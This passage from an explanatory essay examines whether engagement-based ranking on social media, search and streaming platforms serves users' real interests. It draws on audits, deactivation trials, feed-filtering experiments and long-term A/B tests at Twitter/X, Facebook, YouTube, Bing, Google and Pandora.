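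The audit also can't isolate the effect of engagement weights, because the two timelines differed in more than their scoring. The chronological timeline contained only posts from accounts the user followed, while Twitter's ranked timeline also included posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The audit is good evidence that Twitter's selection of political posts was worse, by users' own judgment, than a simple alternative. It doesn't show how much better the selection would have been with, for example, half the weight on replies.

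### Ranking by the survey answers instead

Milli and colleagues also simulated a third timeline from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. Its posts were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement timeline, and readers felt happier.

Most of the drop in partisanship, however, came from removing posts by the other political side. Hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Users disliked attacks on their own side more than attacks on the other side, and a platform that followed this stated preference could leave people with a more one-sided feed.

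The pool of posts was small, and Twitter's own algorithm had picked half of it. Users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more to choose from. Users also rated posts on a three-point scale, which produced many ties. Milli and colleagues first broke ties at random, then tried breaking them in favour of the less hostile post. The second version greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. It did not lower the survey score, since users had rated the tied posts equally. Nobody served either version to users, so their effect on engagement is unknown.

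Another approach is to ask people about their values rather than about individual posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system in which users set weights on values such as tradition or caring for others, and software ranks posts by how strongly they express those values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed substantially from those ranked by engagement.

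### Angry replies on X

Some of the same researchers then asked whether X's existing feed matches its users' values. They published the results in a brief report in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). News outlets reported the results in August 2026.

According to Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, the team recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values. A browser extension collected posts from their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they chose, and their "For You" feed, which shows posts the algorithm selects. An AI model then labelled the values each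 post expressed.

Posts in the Following feed matched users' values, but the values X's algorithm amplified correlated negatively with users' own. The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

By itself, that correlation is weak evidence against engagement ranking. People follow accounts they agree with, so a feed that mixed in strangers' posts at random would also match their values less well than the Following feed. Values are also a less direct measure of the true objective than the question Milli and colleagues asked. Someone who cares deeply about nature may still open X to read about football.

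The better evidence is what people did with the posts, which the researchers tracked for 24 hours. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports that the posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and those Democrats replied to slightly opposed their values on average. Stanford University's own news story, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, but that finding applies only to replies, which made up just 6.8% of interactions.

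In a summary republished by the news site Stuff, three of the researchers argue that even so small a share could steer the feed, because a reply gives X much more information than a like. The published weights allow a rough check. Suppose that 6.8 of every 100 interactions are replies and the rest are likes. With the revised 2023 weights, replies contribute 6.8 × 13.5 ≈ 92 points, while likes contribute 93.2 × 0.5 ≈ 47, about half as much. With the 2026 base weight of 5, replies contribute 34 points, fewer than the likes. The team collected its data in late 2024, between two published versions of the code, so the weights in force then are uncertain, and the argument is plausible but not settled.

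The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats replying more often to posts they object to, which leads the algorithm to show them more such posts. But Petrova also reports that the most popular posts across the platform leaned toward Republican values, so a feed that favoured popular posts would conflict more with Democrats' values even if they never replied to anything. The study was observational, and Epstein told Gault that he didn't want to speculate about which explanation was right.

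Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply predictor was the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies were the cause. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reproduces his post. In July 2026 X gave the predictor what he called a "15x boost" for posts by friends. In the code that JOPR examined, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other, so the weight becomes four times as large, not 15 times.

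In the earlier example, if the user and the friend follow each other, the holiday photo's score rises from 0.24 to 0.54, well above the stranger's claim. The change works by raising friends' posts, but an angry reply to a stranger still counts as a sign of interest, so the problem remains for users whose friends seldom post. Bier says that ragebait has fallen by an order of magnitude, but this again measures what is in the feed, not whether people want what replaced it.

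### What platforms found when they changed the metric

YouTube had a simpler version of the problem. Its recommendations once favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, reasoning that people stop watching a video that disappoints them. Cristos Goodrow, the executive in charge of recommendations, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%. The drop shows how many of the earlier views depended on optimising for views, but it is weak evidence of whether viewers were better off.

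Watch time was also flawed, because people can watch for an hour and regret it. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued" watch time. Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have rated videos, and used the predictions in its ranking. Each metric was closer to what viewers want than the one before, and YouTube changed metrics each time because it had noticed a type of video that the old one scored wrongly.

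Facebook changed its metric in 2018 and partly reversed course. It announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people rather than passive viewing. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment up to thirty. Many users would endorse an aim close to Facebook's. But the points measured how much people interacted, not how meaningful they found it, so a furious argument with many long comments could score highly.

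The company later cut some of the weights. The *Washington Post* reported, also from internal documents, that Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less violent content, and that user activity, the company's own goal, did not fall.

Surveys could help these companies as well as hurt them. Cunningham and colleagues' 2024 review found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, the share of users who keep coming back, compared with no ranking. It also found that platforms can raise retention further by adding measures of quality and survey answers about individual posts.

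In January 2026 Meta's engineers described how they use surveys to help rank Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. They ask a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, train a model to predict the answers, and add its predictions to the ranking. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interest from behaviour were right less than half the time when checked against the survey answers. Survey ratings and engagement both rose in live tests of the new model.

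Meta has a commercial interest in presenting the change as a success. It also trained the model on the survey, so a better survey rating is no longer independent evidence. The rise in engagement is stronger evidence, because predicting survey answers would not help Meta find videos that people watch if those answers were only noise or politeness.

### Does behaviour reveal wants better than surveys do?

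Economists traditionally infer what people want from what they choose, and call the result a revealed preference. They have good reasons to distrust surveys, because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately and may give the answer that makes them look thoughtful. Someone who tells a researcher that they want long articles about foreign policy but watches cooking videos every evening arguably wants cooking videos. On this view, the gap that Milli and colleagues measured comes from a fault in the survey.

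The study's design avoids part of this objection because participants answered about posts in front of them rather than describing their ideal feed in the abstract. They were also candid enough to prefer a timeline with fewer insults to their own side and just as many to the other, which people trying to look high-minded would not choose.

Different kinds of behaviour also suggest different things about what people want. On X, likes and reposts agreed with people's stated values, while replies often didn't. When Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction in its ranking, people used the site as much as before. An analyst who relies on behaviour still has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

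*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, explains why even a well-meaning platform can misjudge what users want. In their model, each user has two sets of preferences. An impulsive "system 1" responds to whatever is tempting, and a reflective "system 2" weighs the value of content against other uses of the time. The user keeps reading if the next post appeals to system 1; otherwise, system 2 determines whether they continue.

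Consider a simplified version with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose the first ten posts in a session are each worth 2 units to the reflective self, later posts are worth nothing, and every post takes 1 unit of time. The reflective self wants to stop after the tenth post, but each post has probability *p* of making the impulsive self read another, so the user reads an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more posts before stopping.

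| Feed | Worthwhile posts | Chance of being hooked (*p*) | Average posts read | Net benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 50% | 11 | 20 − 11 = 9 |
| More tempting | 10 | 90% | 19 | 20 − 19 = 1 |
| More worthwhile | 18 | 50% | 19 | 36 − 19 = 17 |
| More tempting still | 10 | 95% | 29 | 20 − 29 = −9 |

The second and third feeds both produce sessions eight posts longer than the original's, so they look like equal improvements in an A/B test. Yet the second feed nearly wipes out the user's benefit, while the third nearly doubles it. A platform that looked only at session length could not tell which change to keep, even if it wanted only to make its users happy.

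In the last row, the user would be better off never opening the app. The reflective self may realize this and delete the app, in which case engagement rises steadily and then suddenly falls to zero. A platform that relies on falling engagement to warn it of a problem would therefore find out very late. The model also accounts for people who spend hours on a site and say they regret it, which is hard to explain if time spent reveals what they want.

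When the posts that tempt people are also the ones they value on reflection, as may be true of most non-political posts on Twitter, ranking by engagement also gives people more of what they value. The model implies that the relationship between engagement and value depends on the type of content. The Twitter audit fits this, since the same formula improved one part of the timeline and worsened another.

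The model also doesn't require a platform to rely on surveys alone. Milli and colleagues point to methods that use passive behaviour only as far as it predicts people's stated preferences, and to others based on when users return, because opening an app is usually more deliberate than scrolling to the next post. But some people open an app out of habit, dozens of times a day, and for them a return visit may be no more deliberate than another scroll.

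## Does more time on a platform leave people better off?

A person can enjoy most of the posts in a feed and still feel worse for having spent hours on it. Neither viewing time nor ratings of individual posts would reveal that, so some researchers measure well-being, usually by asking people how happy, anxious or depressed they have felt in recent weeks. On average, people who leave Facebook or Instagram feel slightly better.

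That finding can't show whether ranking by engagement caused the harm, because people who quit Facebook also give up friends' photos, groups and advertising. A few newer trials keep people on the platform and change only what the feed shows. They come closer to testing the ranking, and their results on well-being are mixed.

### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation trial, researchers pay randomly chosen users to switch off their accounts, then compare their well-being with that of users who kept theirs. The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues ran one before the 2018 US midterm elections and published it in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. In a sample of about 1,600 people, four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

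Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott joined other academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in a trial about twenty times as large. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off for the six weeks before the election, while the others were offered $25 to stay off for just the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about quitting, which makes it less likely that one group reported feeling better only because that seemed the expected answer.

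| Effect of staying off the platform | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Overall emotional state | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
| Depression (plus means less of it) | +0.039 SD | +0.026 SD |
| Anxiety (plus means less of it) | +0.028 SD | +0.024 SD |
| Time on the platform's app | −37 min a day | −20 min a day |
| Time on all phone apps | −9 min a day | No clear change |

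These figures estimate the effect of staying off the platform completely. In practice, 15% to 20% of the paid groups still used it on any given day, compared with about 90% of the controls. On Facebook, the payment reduced use by about 87%, so the raw difference between the groups was about 0.87 × 0.060 = 0.052 SD. The researchers in effect divided this difference by 0.87 to get 0.060 SD.

The Facebook result is statistically solid. The Instagram result is not significant after adjusting for the 61 outcomes tested in the same trial, most of them political. The average effect of leaving Instagram was small, but it may be larger for young women. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice the estimate for any other group of Instagram users. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and the differences between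 the groups fall just short of significance. On Facebook, by contrast, the gains were larger for people over 35.

### How much is 0.06 SD?

In response to viral posts about the trial, an article in the magazine Reason (2025) argued that the trial found little evidence that social media hurts its users. Meta took part in the research, which might make some readers suspicious of a small effect, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

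The sceptics have a good case that the effect is small, since 0.06 SD is only about two percentile points for a typical user. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness training improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average. The gain from leaving Facebook is 22% as large, and the gain from leaving Instagram is 15% as large. Seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week found an average gain of 0.11 SD. The largest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from a trial with only 140 people.

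The trial also provides little evidence about the people who value Facebook most. Only about one in 500 of those Meta invited ended up in the Facebook sample, and anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave could not take part.

Engagement ranking could have a large effect even if leaving one platform has a small one. In phone records from over a quarter of the participants, about three-quarters of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. These included TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, which also rank by engagement. If such ranking harms people on every platform, much of the harm would not show up when people swap one feed for another.

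Deactivation trials also measure the value of all the time a person spends on a platform, whereas a change in ranking usually adds or removes a few minutes. Someone might benefit from the first twenty minutes a day on Facebook, which bring news of friends, and lose from the next thirty. A trial that removes all fifty minutes measures only the net effect. Additional time could therefore harm users even if the platform benefits them overall, or the reverse.

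The trial's closest test of whether the amount of use matters is a comparison of heavy and light users. If every minute did the same harm, heavy users should have gained more from quitting. Their gains did not differ significantly from light users' gains, but the subgroup estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

### Facebook before the feed

Facebook opened to US colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, when students were already answering a national survey about their mental health. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the staggered rollout as a natural experiment in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Suppose the average symptom score rises by 3 points at a college that has just got Facebook, and by 1 point over the same months at a college that is still waiting. The estimated effect is the 2-point difference. This assumes that scores at the two colleges would otherwise have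 changed by the same amount. They may not have, because Facebook started at Harvard and reached other selective universities early, and their students' mental health may have been changing differently for other reasons.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. More students also said that poor mental health had affected their academic work. The researchers say the likely cause is that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

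A post on a statistics blog, *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), points out that Facebook had profiles and friend lists in those years but no feed of content. There was no ranking, so the study can't show a gap between a ranking metric and what users want. But it does show that a social network can do harm without an engagement-ranked feed, so ranking may not explain all the effects found in the deactivation trials.

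### When leaving alone is worse than staying

Facebook reached a whole campus at once, so the college study includes any effect on students who never signed up. In a deactivation trial, one person leaves while most of their friends stay. If a platform does harm partly by leaving out people who don't use it, the person who leaves still suffers that harm, and the trial understates what everyone would gain by leaving together. The college estimate is larger than the later Facebook one, but the students were younger than the average Facebook user in 2020 and the site was very different.

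*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, whose answers could have real financial consequences. Economists usually value a product by how much a user would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, both platforms made students better off, but they made students worse off once the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use them. Large shares of each platform's active users would prefer that it didn't exist, a finding already reported in a 2023 version of the paper.

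Someone can use an app every day and still wish it didn't exist. In an example with invented numbers, all of a student's friends use TikTok. Compared with a world without TikTok, she is $20 worse off if she joins them, because it takes up her evenings, and $60 worse off if she stays out, because she misses the jokes and the plans. She therefore joins, and she would want $40 to quit alone. But she would pay up to $20 for everyone, including herself, to be off it.

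In the company's data, this student looks the same as someone who loves the app. An ordinary A/B test would not reveal the difference, because it changes her feed while her friends stay on the platform. Her usage shows only that she prefers using TikTok to being the one person without it, so it overstates the app's value to her.

This is a real gap between a proxy metric and users' welfare, but optimisation need not have caused it. Students could be just as stuck on a feed that showed them exactly the posts they asked for, because the harm comes from everyone else being on the platform. The result may be stronger for college students than for most people, because so much of their social life can happen on a single app.

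### Changing the feed but not the platform

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid hostile posts from people who stayed on their platforms. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, it hid every post and comment that, according to a classifier, at least two in ten people would consider rude or disrespectful. The platforms kept supplying such posts to this group at the same rate throughout the six-week experiment.

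As Rafael Jiménez-Durán writes in ProMarket, a University of Chicago online publication, these users spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Users shifted some of their time to sites the extension did not cover, such as Reddit.

The result explains why a feed that ranks by engagement would favour hostile posts. In a second experiment, the researchers surveyed 4,120 people to find out whether such posts leave users worse off. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in a later task, with a higher amount indicating a worse experience. Only some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure. Jiménez-Durán cautions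 against treating a change in engagement as a change in welfare. The survey supports him because it measured both, although in an artificial task rather than on a live feed.

Two of the same researchers later measured mental health on live feeds. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, which cut such posts from about 8% of what people saw to almost nothing. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD compared with the control group. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms, 31% at the start, rose by 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

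Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect, so the smaller number of posts was not the only cause. Hiding hostile posts raised loneliness by 0.34 SD, and the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from friends and other ordinary users. The researchers suggest that people also learn from hostile posts what their friends are arguing about and who is on their side. People may dislike individual angry posts, as users in the Twitter audit seem to have done, and still feel lonelier without them.

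The size of the effect is hard to believe, because it would mean that hiding one post in thirteen does more than twice as much harm as quitting Facebook does good. The estimate is based on 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and its uncertainty range is wide, from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. It is more credible because people in the two groups were about equally likely to drop out, and because the effect was similar during the 2024 election campaign and in a second round in 2025.

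If both field trials are right, toxic posts raised engagement and also improved the mental health of the people who saw them, so engagement and mental health moved in the same direction. Critics of engagement ranking would have predicted the opposite. But toxic posts also affect people other than the viewer. In the 2022 trial, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones, which benefits everyone who reads them.

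Filtering a feed is different from changing how a platform ranks it. Gauthier and colleagues came closer to testing the ranking itself by randomly assigning X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement, the proxy metric, by 0.14 SD but had no significant effect on well-being, an independent measure of the objective. However, that comparison included only 1,206 people, and the margin of error on engagement was ±0.11 SD. If the trial measured well-being about as precisely, it could easily have missed an effect as large as that of quitting Facebook.

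Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger, longer trial with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave most of them one of five alternative feeds, while the rest kept the platform's own ranking. One feed moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults down. Another added news from 95 credible outlets, and a third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

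For the five feeds, the researchers replaced engagement with their own proxies, which look better for society, such as a language model's judgement that a post would appeal to both parties. Taken together, the feeds made supporters of the two parties slightly less hostile to each other, by 0.027 SD, and had no detectable effect on well-being. But people reported slightly worse experiences on social media (−0.038 SD), mainly because of the added news and the challenges to stereotypes.

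The alternative feeds reduced daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. They did not measurably change people's well-being, yet a company that judged them by time spent would have rejected them on Facebook and favored them on X. The increase on X also suggests that its own ranking did not maximize time spent.

Trials of ranking may need to be much larger to detect an effect on well-being. If ranking accounted for half of the 0.06 SD that people gain by leaving Facebook, a simple comparison would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Surveying people beforehand lowers that number, which helped Stray and colleagues detect such a small change in party hostility. But mood probably varies more from month to month than feelings about political parties do, so detecting an equally small change in mood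 would require more people.

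## What happens when a live metric is pushed harder or for longer?

The trials described so far compared a few versions of a feed over weeks or months. To find the rise and fall seen in simulated tests, researchers would have to push a live proxy to several levels and measure the objective at each. They would also have to wait, because users can take a year to react to a worse product. Usually only the company can run such an experiment, and the few that companies have published show that an early gain can turn into a loss over time. There is much less evidence that pushing a proxy too hard has taken a live system past the point where the objective peaks.

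### Worse search results, more searches

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a software fault gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. The fault was a great success by the two main long-term goals that Bing's executives had set, which were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search.

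People who did not find what they wanted searched again and clicked more on the ads, which now looked useful next to the bad results.

To find a better metric, the team split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The team chose to increase sessions per user, because satisfied users come back more often. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to compare versions in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a high number can mean that people are struggling and a low one that they have given up.

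Suppose a user has ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 20. If bad results push her to 2.2 queries per session, she makes 22. If she later returns only nine times a month, she makes 19.8, fewer than at the start. A short test would have ended before that drop.

Kohavi and colleagues assumed this later loss but did not measure it. Better evidence comes from a 2013 study, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users worked harder to complete the same tasks, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The true objective was finding an answer quickly, and users presumably took longer to do that from the first day, but return visits took time to decline.

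Revenue can also rise without making the product worse. Bing later adopted a criterion that weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, describes a Bing test in which revenue rose dramatically and the user-experience measures did not significantly decline. Revenue alone would not have distinguished this change from the fault, which also raised revenue.

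### How Google measured what users learn about ads

People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which Google's researchers call ad blindness. Good ads have the opposite effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why these effects are hard to measure. If Google shows one group extra ads for three months, clicks change immediately because there are more ads to click. That direct effect also varies with the season and with other updates to the site, and this variation can hide the slower change in users' habits.

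The team's first solution was to show both groups the same page once the three months were over. Any difference that remained had to come from what the users had learned. But this gave no results until the end, so the team added a second comparison. Each day it drew a fresh random group from users who almost always saw the normal page, and gave them the extra ads for that day only. They saw the same page as the long-term group but had not had time to learn from it, so a difference in clicking between the two groups measured the learning so far. (Google tracked browser cookies, which only roughly correspond to people.)

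After each of ten changes to the ads, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The estimated learning rate was roughly the same in all ten cases. The quality of the ads determined whether willingness rose or fell.

Such learning can mislead a company. In an illustrative example, extra ads raise clicks by 10% at once, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 15%, with half of the remaining fall happening every six weeks. A two-week test ends with clicks up 6.6%. After about eight weeks the gain has disappeared, and in the long run clicks are down 6.5%, because 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935.

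Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but give no figures for either. If so, the old number of ads was past the point where more ads increased Google's long-run revenue, which makes this the closest published case to a peak in a live system. The only measure of whether searchers were better off in the published account is their willingness to click.

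### Nine levels of advertising on Pandora

The best evidence on different levels of pressure comes from Pandora, an internet radio service that plays ads between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Huang, Reiley and Riabov first circulated the results in 2018. Pandora assigned listeners to nine groups, which combined three, four or six ad breaks an hour with one ad, two ads or an alternation of one and two in each break. A large control group kept the usual schedule.

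The schedules ranged from 3 to 12 ads an hour, but the differences were smaller in practice because advertisers did not fill every slot and the experiment changed ads only in the mobile app. The group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest. The table shows five of the ten groups. The last column is a rough calculation that multiplies the first two.

| Schedule | Ads heard per hour | Listening in final month (control = 100) | Total ads heard (control = 100) |
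|---|---|---|---|
| 3 breaks, 1 ad each | 2.7 | 101.8 | 77 |
| 4 breaks, 1 ad each | 3.1 | 101.1 | 86 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 4 breaks, 2 ads each | 4.3 | 98.2 | 115 |
| 6 breaks, 2 ads each | 5.0 | 97.1 | 134 |

Listening fell in a straight line, by 2.1% for each additional ad per hour. The researchers tested for a curve and found no significant one, so there was no sudden drop and no early stage in which more ads increased listening.

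Total ads heard, which is closer to what Pandora sells, kept rising. With *a* ads per hour, the fitted line makes the total proportional to

*a*(107.6 − 2.08*a*).

This has the same form as the best-of-*n* curve from the simulated tests, and it peaks at about 26 ads an hour. That is five times the highest average any group heard, too far outside the data to take literally. It still suggests that the experiment stayed well below the point where more ads per hour would mean fewer ads heard. Pandora kept its advertising revenue confidential, so the effect on profit is unknown.

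The effect of ads on listening grew over the course of Pandora's test. At first, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, it reduced listening by 0.07%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. Only about 18% of the fall came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or not at all, which supports Bing's choice to measure return visits rather than activity within a visit.

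Paid subscriptions, which remove the ads, rose 0.14 percentage points for each additional ad per hour. People were paying to escape a worse free service, so a company that treated new subscriptions as a sign of satisfaction would have been wrong.

Newer experiments support both the slow response and its small size. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) varied the ads heard by more than seven million Pandora users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took over a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension and found that hiding 82% of ads increased time on the platform by only 6%. That is about 0.07% more time for each 1% reduction in ads, close to Pandora's long-run figure, though the services are very different.

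People may mind the ads even if their use changes only slightly, since they may stay for their friends. But not all ads are a burden. Goli and colleagues cite a study in which people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, perhaps because the ads contained useful information.

### Fewer notifications and better posts

Notifications are an easy way to get more people to open an app that day. For more than a year, Facebook ran an experiment in which it sent people only the notifications it considered relevant. Sigerson and colleagues, citing the company's 2022 account, report that time spent on Facebook fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. They do not give the size of either change. The table compares this experiment with other long ones described by them and by Cunningham and colleagues.

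| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality scores from its ranking | Most activity measures rose, with views up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
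| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

In the first three cases the early result had the wrong sign. Pinterest's gain shrank but did not disappear. At Facebook, the quality scores that mattered most held back clickbait and pages full of ads, so removing those scores pushed the feed harder toward engagement. All four experiments measured use, so they don't show whether users were better off.

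Each of these companies tested a single change and tracked its effect over time, whereas in the simulated tests the true reward fell as researchers optimised harder. An effect can reverse over time without any increase in optimisation pressure, because people are slow to notice that a product has changed. Such a reversal is therefore weak evidence for an overoptimisation curve.

*Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes an experiment in which a platform raised the limit on how many notifications it could send each user. When no filter held back the less useful ones, the number of daily users kept rising slightly up to the highest limit, but people opened a smaller share of the notifications they received. More people also seemed to become unreachable by notification, though that trend was not statistically significant.

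Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications without a decline in engagement after it changed how it chose them (Meta, 2022). It used to choose notifications by how likely people were to click on them, but some of those people would have opened the app anyway. The new model instead looks for notifications that get people to open the app when they otherwise wouldn't. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) warns that repetitive notifications can come to feel like spam and lead people to turn them off. That would explain Facebook's result, since even better notifications can't bring back people who have turned them off.

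Optimizing harder for engagement can also increase use for years. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016. According to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite, those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Facebook found in 2018 that a mostly chronological feed cut time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. A longer test would have made ranking look better for use.

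### Surrogate metrics

Surrogate metrics are short-term measures that companies choose because they predict long-term ones. The simplest is an early reading of the same metric, such as using activity in the first week to predict activity after six months. A more complex surrogate combines several early measures into a forecast.

Surrogates usually work. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Microsoft's researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and could not find one. Most of the experts at the workshop Sigerson and colleagues describe thought reversals were rare and that the published literature exaggerates them because they are interesting. That caution applies to the cases above, but Netflix's two months is short compared with Pandora's one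 year or Facebook's two years.

The size of an effect is less reliable than its direction. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect follows the same kind of curve as Google's, a two-week test captures only about 30% of it.

The larger danger comes when a company optimises for the surrogate, as in the earlier example of notifications sent every seven days to raise day-7 activity. Let Δ*S* be a product change's effect on the surrogate and Δ*Y* its effect on the long-term outcome. Then

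Δ*Y* = *b*Δ*S* + *D*,

where *b* is the relationship found in past experiments and *D* is any effect on the outcome that the surrogate misses. Forecasts are accurate as long as *D* stays close to zero, but some of the easiest ways to raise *S* have a large negative *D*.

Bing's fault fits this pattern. The 10% rise in queries is real, and the other figures here are hypothetical. If each 1% rise in queries had previously gone with 0.5% more use a year later, the 10% rise would have predicted 5% more use. But if bad results also drove away 8% of later use, use would fall by 3%. The old relationship came from changes that made people want to search more, and it no longer held when bad results forced them to.

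Companies can also get *b* wrong if they estimate it from ordinary records instead of experiments. Advertisers on Pandora limit how often one person hears the same ad, so people who listen for many hours run out of ads. The records therefore show heavy listeners hearing fewer ads per hour, which makes it look as if ads drive people away much more than they do. When Goli and colleagues tracked the same listeners over time without using the random assignment, they overestimated the effect on listening about threefold. Other estimates from such records suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them.

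*PROXIMA* (2026) proposes checking surrogates against past experiments. It scores how closely effects on the surrogate track long-term effects, how often the two have the same sign, and how often the surrogate gives the wrong direction for a particular group of users. A surrogate can be right on average but wrong for new users, for example. But past experiments cover only the kinds of change a company has already tried.

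### Is a user who comes back better off?

Long-term use is only a proxy for benefit, and its reliability depends on the product. Unhappy users of a search engine can switch to another in seconds, so return visits are fairly good evidence that it helps. Return visits are weaker evidence for a social network, as with the students who used TikTok but wished it did not exist. Facebook's better-chosen notifications may have served people well, or may only have been more effective at bringing them back.

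Facebook has tested one large ranking change against measures other than how much people use the site. In 2018, after it began to favour "meaningful social interactions", it surveyed 100,000 people, including a group that had kept the old ranking for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook found no difference in general well-being between the groups. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could probably have detected a difference of 0.02 SD, a third of what people gain by leaving Facebook altogether. In another long-running comparison that year, 0.5% more people gave the highest satisfaction rating under the new ranking than under the old one.

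## What if a recommender changes what people want?

Long experiments can show whether people keep using a product, but not whether they stay because it serves them or because it has changed what they want. A preference shift is a change in what users want caused by the system they use. Afterward, the same feed can be good by users' current preferences but bad by the ones they had when they joined.

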